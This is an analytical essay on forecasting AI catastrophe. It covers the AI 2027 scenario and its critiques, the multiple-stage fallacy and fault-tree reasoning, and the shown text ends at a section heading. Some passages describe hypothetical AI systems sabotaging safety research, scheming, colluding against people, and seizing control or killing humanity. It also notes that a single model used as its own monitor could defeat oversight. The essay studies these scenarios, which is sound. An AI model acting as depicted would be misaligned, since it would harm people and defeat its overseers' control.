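The most widely read scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The story starts in mid-2025. By early 2027, AI systems have nearly automated coding at the leading American company, and China has stolen the company's best model. The AI systems speed up research on their own successors and go from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. The company's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes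 on whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going, misaligned AI systems gradually come to run almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works, although nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They also said being concrete meant depicting only one of many possible futures. These statements are consistent, because a best guess can be more probable than any other story of the same length and still be very improbable.

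The most likely year in a forecast can still have a low probability. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its writers' *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The mode and median differ when a forecast has a long tail. If 2027 has a 15% chance and no other year has more than 12%, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never.

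In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, scenario co-author Eli Lifland said that he and his colleagues tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. On smaller points they had to pick something, even if it was improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI has in the story. He now puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If we take 20% for the goals and 50% for the killing, and treat them as independent, those two details together have a 10% chance, and including the theft, the vote and the dates would lower it further.

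Choosing the most likely event every time would also have made the story unrealistic, as Lifland explained. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary. An author who always writes the most likely thing will leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, even though any particular surprise will almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thought the scenario should perhaps have included more surprises.

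The authors wrote a story partly because readers find one more compelling. Lifland said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write one if people are ignoring a real danger. But a story about something that won't happen would also feel more real than an argument, so the feeling isn't evidence that the story is likely. The authors did try to limit this effect. They wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

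### The criticism of the model behind the story

The scenario came with five research supplements and computer simulations. Titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a long critique that focused on the forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person.

One of the two methods behind this forecast starts from AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete 80% of the time. The forecasters put about 40% on a curve in which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *all* the doublings is then

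4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026.

titotal also fitted two curves to the same eleven measurements. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. So the data couldn't choose between them, and the forecast depended heavily on which curve the forecasters had picked. titotal objected less to rough models than to presenting one as rigorous research alongside a gripping story.

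This seems right, and the supplements may have affected some readers as the motive did in the story of the importer, by making the scenario look better supported without adding much support for its dates. Lifland said on AXRP that the timelines forecast mostly explained the authors' reasoning and hadn't generated the plot, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

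Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model, put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

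### How the predictions turned out

A detailed scenario has an advantage over a vague one because it makes many predictions that people can check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) graded the group's own predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predicted events were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a pace of 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

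| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome, as the authors graded it |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| AI "personal assistants" appear in 2025 but few people use them | Correct |
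| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
| AI automates much more coding in early 2026 | "Very on-point" |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

Todd (2026), who was not part of the *AI 2027* project, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Nearly all had expected slower progress, but the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than most.

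Then AI progress sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the scenario. A speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance under their newer model. They now all expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down.

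The date in the title therefore looks much more plausible than it did a year ago, even though titotal's criticisms of the 2025 model were largely sound. The reason to take 2027 seriously now is the evidence that has appeared since then, particularly METR's estimate, which its researchers consider compatible with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

These grades can easily mislead in either direction. If *AI 2027* is read as a claim that every event in it will happen as described, it is already false, because China didn't combine its projects on schedule. That hardly matters to someone using it as a rough guide. In the story, competition with China pushes the company to keep going despite the warning signs. American companies might put the same pressure on one another if they are only a month or two apart, so the failed prediction may concern only a detail.

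However, the successful predictions are mostly about how fast AI improves and how much money it makes. They don't test the claims that AI systems will work together against people, that governments will put them in charge anyway, or that people will be unable to take back control. A reader who now accepts the early steps should consider the whole story more likely, since doubt about those steps no longer lowers its probability, but they still need separate reasons to believe the later ones.

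### What a detailed scenario can and cannot show

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

Writing a scenario can also expose a gap that a summary would hide. The *AI 2027* team tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe. Lifland said they couldn't make the international politics believable, so the slowdown ending relies on a short delay being enough. Anyone who relies on a longer delay should explain how the politics would work, though the team's failure doesn't prove that such a delay is impossible.

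If the author makes no mistakes, a detailed scenario shows that its events are consistent with each other, so the scenario is at least possible. To show that it is *likely*, the author would have to estimate how probable each step is, and how probable other scenarios are that start in the same place and end differently. Adding detail to the chosen scenario doesn't provide those estimates.

Readers can guard against these errors by writing down how likely they think an outcome is before they read a scenario that ends in it. For example, they might estimate the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2035, then estimate it again after reading. If their estimate has risen, they should be able to name what they learned, such as a route they hadn't considered or an obstacle that turned out to be weak. If they can't, the increase probably came from the storytelling.

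Detail can also make a hopeful story seem too likely. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*. On AXRP, Lifland described the planned scenario as one in which the American government acts as the authors hope it will. Working out detailed rules for an international agreement may well make one easier to reach. But a description of how governments could cooperate is not evidence that they will, even if readers finish it feeling that cooperation is likely.

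## Errors that make a long chain seem too unlikely

People who have learned to distrust detailed stories can make the opposite mistake and judge a prediction too unlikely. They break it into steps, give each step a modest probability, multiply, and get a number so small that the event hardly seems worth discussing. Yudkowsky first called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and later renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy.

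### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

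By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's numbers, his chance of passing the other two was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Betting markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky objects mainly to the 25%, not the 2%. Events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty, and Trump's success surprised a lot of people. But Silver's numbers implied that even after beating the field for months, Trump would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage. To match the market, a forecaster would have needed about 90% for one of those stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded wildly overconfident the previous August.

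Silver later wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky," in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He said his big mistake was that his early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model. Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time. So Silver may have gone wrong mostly by setting the data aside, which he could have done without listing any stages.

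Wang also mentions a claim from Silver's essay that the starting estimate should have been 10–12%. If it had been 11%, spread evenly over the six stages, each stage would have had a 69% chance and the last two together 48%, well short of the market's 74%. To get 11% at the start and 74% in late March, a forecaster needs about 62% for each of the first four stages and 86% for each of the last two. The later stages have to be more likely than the earlier ones, so raising every number by the same amount isn't enough.

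### Three ways to get too low an answer

Yudkowsky blames three errors. One is weak conditioning. The chain rule needs conditional probabilities, and Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring. Silver knows perfectly well what a conditional probability is. But supposing that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him do it. (Critics of the ten-step AGI forecast had a similar worry about its later steps.)

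Another error is to ignore alternatives that would make a step on the list unnecessary. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. According to the later account on Arbital, it did matter, because Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight at the convention and the sixth stage never took place. Weak conditioning could also be to blame, since anyone who had pictured a candidate arriving with enough delegates to win would have put the sixth stage close to 100%.

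The remaining error is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities, which makes the total probability fall with every stage added. The traveller made this error when she split each leg of her journey into three parts and gave every part 90% out of habit. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. He also thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error. They have learned that things people call 90% likely happen less often than that, so they avoid saying 90% even when it is right.

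### One candidate, two explanations

Weak conditioning is the hardest of these errors to notice, because each number can look reasonable when considered alone.

Silver's team at first compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whom Morris (2016) describes as flimsy candidates from the past. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2/3 chance that a new candidate is flimsy too and has a 30% chance of passing each stage. There is a 1/3 chance that he is a serious contender, with a 90% chance at each stage. The forecaster's overall probability for any one stage is

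1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30% = 50%

If 1,000 of 3,000 such candidates are serious and 2,000 are flimsy, about 531 of the serious ones pass all six stages, since 0.9⁶ is 53.1%. Only one or two of the flimsy ones do. In total, about 533 of the 3,000 pass, or 18%, which is more than eleven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances together.

| Stage | Chance of passing, judged alone | Chance of passing, given that he passed all earlier stages | Chance that he is serious, once he has passed it |
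|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 79% | 93% |
| 4 | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% | 99.7% |

After four stages about 656 serious candidates are left and only 16 flimsy ones. The early stages have done most of the work of telling the two kinds apart, so the chance of passing the last two is 79%, not 25%. The forecaster who wrote 50% six times was right about every stage taken alone, and went wrong only by multiplying those six numbers together. (The 79% is close to the market's 74%, but these numbers are invented, so the match is no evidence about what Silver should have thought.)

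The size of the error depends on how different the two explanations are. If serious candidates passed each stage 60% of the time and flimsy ones 45%, the overall pass rate for each stage could still be 50%, but the chance of passing all six would be 2.1%, hardly more than the 1.6% for independent stages. So a critic who says that the steps are correlated should also say what could make them all come true together, and how much more likely it would make each one.

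Conditioning more carefully on earlier steps doesn't always raise the probabilities of later ones. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that power-seeking AI systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage. If that happened, it would suggest that people were bad at controlling AI, and so were more likely to lose control altogether. But it might also frighten governments into taking measures they wouldn't otherwise have considered, which would make a total loss of control less likely. A forecaster has to weigh both effects, and could reasonably end up with a lower probability than before.

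### What superforecasters made of Carlsmith's premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, to review Carlsmith's 2021 report and put a probability on each of its six premises. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could question one another. They last updated their estimates in May 2023.

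The forecasters' final medians were 80% for APS systems being feasible by 2070, 90% for strong incentives to build them, and 58% for safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. They gave 25% to high-impact failures, 5% to those failures growing into permanent disempowerment, and 40% to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the forecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times as high.

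It is tempting to read that gap as the multiple-stage fallacy at work. But a median is only the middle answer to one question, and the middle answers to different questions can come from different people. Three invented forecasters show what can happen:

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cara | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

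The medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, but the median for both steps together is 9%, even though all three forecasters multiplied correctly. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median for both steps. If Cara had answered 80% for each step, the product would be 64% and the median for both steps would still be 9%.

A cleaner test would compare the product of each forecaster's stage probabilities with their direct estimate of the final outcome. The survey explained the worry about multiplying stages, then asked forecasters whether the product differed from the number they would have given directly, and in which direction. Even a consistent difference wouldn't show which number was wrong. The direct estimate could be too high, for example, because someone who thinks an outcome is very unlikely may write 1% as the smallest number that comes to mind.

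The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his original figure, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. These are also products of medians, so they are rough, but it would be hard to explain a fiftyfold difference that way. The superforecasters thought it quite likely that companies would face tempting but dangerous systems, and still expected things to turn out all right.

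Weak conditioning would distort the 5% most. A forecaster has to picture a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, then estimate what happens next. Someone who does this might still say 5% if they expect a strong response, but someone thinking about the world as it was in 2023 could easily give the same number. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which they put at 40%, because he regards how bad such a world would be as largely a question of ethics. Replacing the 40% with his 95% would raise the product to 0.5%.

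Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that take so long to resolve. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives about 2.4%. This is consistent with their 1% estimate, which covers 130 fewer years, but anyone who quotes the 1% as the superforecasters' view of AI risk should mention that it stops at 2070.

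### Judgements that move together

A forum user called aront, in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), argues that estimating a probability in stages gives answers that are systematically too low, even when people try to condition properly. aront thinks critics overstate the problem of ignored alternatives, and would put fairly little probability on a catastrophe that bypasses Carlsmith's premises, for example. aront is more concerned that a person's judgements about different steps come from the same few assumptions.

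Someone who believes that strong incentives usually defeat safeguards will expect companies both to build APS systems and to deploy dangerous ones. Someone who expects sudden jumps in ability will think alignment is harder and takeover easier. If a sceptic with the opposite assumptions is asked to imagine that an early premise is true, they ought to question the assumption that made it seem unlikely, and so revise several later answers. Most people change only the one answer and keep the assumption, often because they have never put it into words.

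To illustrate this, aront took the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave each premise and converted them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%. Reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability mostly tended to give the others higher probabilities too. But there were only a few reviewers, the correlations weren't independent of one another, and aront tells readers to put almost no trust in the result.

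Even in a large sample, a correlation between reviewers' estimates for different premises would be evidence about how reviewers differ and wouldn't show that any of them had conditioned badly. A pessimist who gives every premise a high probability and an optimist who gives every premise a low one can both be consistent. The correlation matters more to a third person who can't decide between them. Suppose there are six premises. The pessimist gives each 90%, so the conclusion gets 53%, and the optimist gives each 10%, so the conclusion gets one in a million. If the third person averages the estimates premise by premise, each premise gets 50% and the conclusion gets 1.6%. If they think each reviewer is equally likely to be right, they should average the two final probabilities instead, which gives 27%.

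aront's other argument is about disagreement. A trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even without finding out what the market knew. In the same way, a sceptic who imagines that the first three premises have come true is imagining a world in which the people who predicted them were right three times. Those people's opinion of the fourth premise should now count for more.

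That is a good argument, but its strength depends on who else got those predictions right. Many people expect AI to become very capable and also expect it to be safe. The arrival of very capable AI would prove wrong anyone who had said it was impossible, but it wouldn't favour the pessimists over these optimists, who had predicted it too.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The exchange is unusually useful because the blogger had tried to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy.

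His argument lists five ways for humanity to escape. The last column is worked out from his numbers.

| Way out | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail | Chance of catastrophe that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Further work on alignment makes them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
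| They aren't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The Bulldog still thinks it is insane to run a 2.6% risk of everyone dying, and he adds about 8% for people misusing AI. He also anticipates the charge of fallacy. Each of his numbers assumes that the earlier ways of avoiding disaster have failed. He thinks his case differs from Silver's because Trump would very probably get through the remaining stages if he got through three, while a misaligned AI that had given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

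Harms replies that people can think they are conditioning on the earlier stages without doing it. When the Bulldog explains why further alignment work would probably succeed, he mentions steering an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. But the row for further alignment work applies only if roughly this kind of training has already failed. The Bulldog also hopes to catch AI systems scheming. Harms points out that catching one doesn't make it safe. It might persuade people to stop, but the table counts that possibility elsewhere.

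This criticism seems right. The Bulldog's best defence is that by "ordinary" he means the amount of training that companies would do anyway, so more of the same might work where less had failed. But the failure would still be evidence against the method. If it lowers the chance that further alignment work succeeds from 70% to 30%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6%. If the same world is also worse at reacting to near misses, and the 60% becomes 30%, the total is about 11%. Neither change adds a new route to disaster or requires an extreme probability.

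Harms at first thought the Bulldog meant only reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an AI learns from people's ratings of its answers. A commenter suggested that the Bulldog was using the term loosely for all the standard alignment methods, and Harms checked with the Bulldog and accepted the correction. The correction weakens Harms's attack on the second row, much of which concerned the faults of RLHF. But it strengthens the complaint about double counting, because the more methods the second row covers, the fewer are left for the third.

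Harms lists five steps in the near-miss scenario: an AI does something frightening, people notice, they band together against it, they win, and they keep a valuable technology banned more or less for good. The Bulldog had remarked in his review that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Harms quotes this back at him and calls the Bulldog's own 60% estimate insanely overconfident.

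Harms is also multiplying stages, so the same objection applies. People who were frightened enough to unite against an AI and defeat it would probably be frightened enough to keep it banned. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all of them happening is 65%. Harms may well be right that 60% is too high, but a long list of steps isn't enough to show that.

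Harms also says the list leaves out some routes, such as a single rogue system among many safe ones, or people gradually losing influence as they compete to keep up. He would replace the five stages with two questions: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it would be fine if they did. A near miss that leads to a ban would fall under the first question.

Using two questions leaves less room for double counting, but it doesn't bring the two men's estimates much closer. On the Bulldog's figures, the chance of catastrophe in worlds where someone builds superintelligence and no near miss stops it is still only about 3%. Harms thinks anyone below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. The Bulldog's number is low because his second and third rows together give a 91% chance that somebody makes the systems safe. If that were 50% and nothing else changed, his total would be 14%. So most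 of the disagreement is about alignment, and Harms admits that their dispute over how well current training works is probably the hardest to resolve.

### In defence of working in stages

Yudkowsky advised people never to reason this way. He said that he never had, and that nobody should try it if even Silver couldn't do it successfully.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on the earlier ones, is a valid method because the chain rule is always true. The product can be too low only if one of the probabilities is too low or the event could happen without one of the steps. Someone who skips the stages and guesses 2% for the whole event could be making the same mistakes, but nobody would be able to find them. A commenter under a repost of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves unclear whether the fallacy is breaking an event into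 stages or making certain mistakes while doing so. People can then dismiss an argument merely because it has stages.

Something similar happened to the blogger Jeff Kaufman after he estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people when they die, in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy but didn't say which numbers were wrong. Kaufman went through the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

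His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said. He had looked for alternative routes and found none that mattered. For instance, he thought thawing and reviving the body itself had less than a 0.1% chance of working, because the chemicals that protect it from the cold are so toxic. He granted that his first version had been careless with middling probabilities, since his various categories for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, but he had fixed that in a later one. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a threshold above which he would sign up, so he hadn't been looking for a low answer.

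Kaufman conceded that imagining a surprise is much weaker than living through one, and called this a reason to take staged predictions less seriously. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay showed how this weakness might have affected Kaufman's estimate. His numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the long storage would both go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful, and then somebody would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people. The estimate had around 30 steps, so it's hard to believe that Kaufman traced every such connection, however careful he was.

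Kaufman still thought the method was good because it makes people consider each step and guards against planning as though nothing will go wrong. His example of a success was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict sales. If 20% of a website's visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 1,000 visitors should bring 10 sales. He said such estimates do much better than guessing the final figure directly.

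Multiplying the probabilities of each stage works for a shop's sales funnel because the shop can estimate them by counting the thousands of people who pass through each week. There is no comparable data on civilisations building superintelligence, so people have to make the probabilities up, and the multiple-stage fallacy concerns the errors that result.

Forecasting tournaments are closer to the AI case because they also rely on people's judgement. In a comment copied into the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, without any scores, and the questions were mostly short-range. Still, it is better evidence about how skilled people use the method than two examples chosen by a critic. Kaufman asked for more cases where staging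 had succeeded or failed, which are needed to find out whether it does more good than harm.

Until someone collects them, anyone who accuses an argument of the multiple-stage fallacy should be able to explain what is wrong with the reasoning behind a particular step's probability, or name a route that the argument left out. Harms did this for the Bulldog's third row, where he found the same arguments counted twice, but Yudkowsky didn't do it for Kaufman's argument.

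### When survival is the long chain

Most people who bring up the multiple-stage fallacy are defending predictions of catastrophe, but the fallacy can make any outcome seem less likely than it is, including a good one.

In Harms's example, humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a hundred years. Someone who has no idea what 2093 will be like might guess a 99% chance of surviving that year, which sounds generous. Making the same guess for all hundred years implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Someone who thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the century needs an average of about 99.95% per year, and few people would give a number that high unprompted.

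Weak conditioning distorts this example too. A civilisation that has lived alongside superintelligence for 67 years has probably found a way to make it safe, so its chance of surviving the 68th year should be much higher than its chance of surviving the first.

Soares lists things he thinks must go right for people to survive, and they form a similar chain. If there were ten independent requirements, each with a 70% chance of being met, people would have only about a 3% chance of surviving. But a world that solved alignment in time might well have done so because its developers were careful and its governments gave them room to work, and such developers would also be better at meeting the other requirements, such as keeping the technology from leaking.

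## Counting other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome. If other routes could lead to the same outcome, a forecaster has to include those too. How much they add depends on how often the routes would occur together.

### Combining the probabilities

Suppose a forecaster sees three routes to an AI catastrophe and gives them 4%, 3% and 2%. Out of 10,000 imagined futures, the routes occur in 400, 300 and 200. If no future contains more than one of them, 900 futures end badly and the total is 9%. If the routes are independent, a few futures contain two or three. To avoid counting those more than once, we work out the chance of escaping every route and subtract it from 1:

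1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 8.7%

The smaller routes might occur only in futures where the largest one also occurs. They would then add nothing, and the total would be 4%. A forecaster who doesn't know how the routes are related can say only that the total is between 4% and 9%.

Adding up probabilities this small is a decent shortcut unless the routes overlap heavily, but the sum can be much too high when the probabilities are larger. Routes at 40%, 30% and 20% add up to 90%, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 66%.

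Correlation is a reason to raise the probability of a chain but to lower the combined probability of several alternative routes. For a given chance of delay on each leg, the traveller is more likely to arrive on time if snow would delay every leg at once than if the delays are independent. But someone who tries to reach a friend by phone, by email and through a neighbour is less likely to succeed if the same thing, such as the friend's month-long trek in the mountains, would defeat all three attempts than if each could fail independently.

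### Fault trees

Engineers combine chains and alternatives in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces a tree for the release of radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. Groundwater might carry the waste out after an earth movement, accidental drilling or the bad sealing of a shaft. A large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano could also release it without any groundwater. Proving that the mine would always stay dry would therefore rule out most of the diagram, but not these three events.

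A fault tree also makes it easier to notice when two routes share a requirement. Suppose an AI takeover requires a dangerous system (60%) and governments failing to respond (50%), while a gradual loss of control requires companies to hand most decisions to AI (60%) and the same government failure. If these three conditions are independent, each route has a 30% chance. Neither can happen if governments respond, so the chance of at least one happening is 50% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42%. Treating the two routes as independent would give 51%.

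Missing a shared cause can matter far more when the tree describes safeguards. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. If each system independently had a one in a hundred chance of failing, all five would fail together one time in ten billion. A one in ten thousand chance of a fire reaching the cables would make losing all five a million times more likely. An AI company could make the same mistake by using copies of one model to write its code, review it and watch for sabotage, since a single flaw in the model could make all three fail.

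*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the American nuclear regulator's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The study also used event trees, which work in the opposite direction, from an initial failure to the successes and failures that might follow. A committee that later reviewed the study was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

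Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think these methods need a lot of adaptation to suit AI. A fault tree works best when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and its failures can be hard to spot. In one adaptation, assessors go systematically through what a system can do, what it knows, what it can access and where it could cause harm. They trace paths from the system to the harm and back, write down their assumptions, and give a range for the risk because they have no failure records from which to calculate a precise figure.

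Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. It can represent common causes properly, but someone has to supply the probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 of them, and few experts could give 32 sensible estimates about, for example, how governments would respond to a rogue AI.

### Peirce's cable

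In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that Descartes and his followers had replaced the varied arguments of the Middle Ages with a single thread of inference, which often depended on premises that were easy to overlook. Peirce wanted philosophers to rely on many different arguments, as the successful sciences do. He thought reasoning should form a cable, whose fibres "may be ever so slender, provided they are sufficiently numerous and intimately connected", rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

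Defenders of the case for AI risk who say it doesn't depend on any one premise are describing an argument like Peirce's cable. The fibres of that cable are reasons to believe something, whereas routes are different ways for it to happen. A rash, a fever and a blood test can all be reasons to diagnose a single case of measles. Bad wiring, a candle or lightning could each burn down a house, but none of these is evidence for the others.

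Five good reasons to expect AI systems to seek power would strengthen one step in Carlsmith's argument, but they wouldn't add a second route to catastrophe. If the argument also requires governments to respond badly, that step is as doubtful as before. The five reasons can also provide less support than they seem to if they share an assumption. For example, if they all assume that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue a goal, a reader who rejects that assumption can't rely on any of them.

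### Soares's case that ruin is the default

People kept telling Nate Soares that his argument seemed to need an improbable series of events to produce a catastrophe. Soares replied in 2022 that they had it backwards, because survival was the outcome that needed so much to go right. He sorted the requirements into three groups:

- **The state of the world.** There has to be a workable plan for using AI to prevent anyone's AI from destroying the world. A leading organisation has to accept the plan and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
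- **Technical alignment.** Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation that gets there first.** Its staff have to care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep the technology from spreading.

His figure of more than 90% for ruin covers misalignment alone and leaves out deliberate misuse.

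Soares agreed that these requirements are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. He also accepted that adding more requirements could never lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes very competent about AI and meets each group of requirements 95% of the time. Otherwise, it meets each group only 20% of the time. Each group then has a 27.5% chance of being met overall, and multiplying the chances for three groups gives 2.1%. The real chance of survival is 9.3%, nearly all of it from the futures where humanity is competent. With ten groups, the product would fall to about one in 400,000, but the real chance would still be 6%.

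Soares's confidence comes mainly from doubting that people will handle AGI much more competently than they seem to handle everything else, rather than from the length of his list. He says that being wrong about this is the one thing that could defeat his whole argument. His main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private testing early in the pandemic. In an exchange with him, Carlsmith pointed to nuclear power, where the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to a strong backlash. Two conflicting examples seem like weak evidence that the chance of a competent response is as low as Soares needs it to be.

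He also concedes that some items could make up for others. For instance, a very good technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. That is another reason for the chance of survival to be higher than the product.

### Which outcome gets the list

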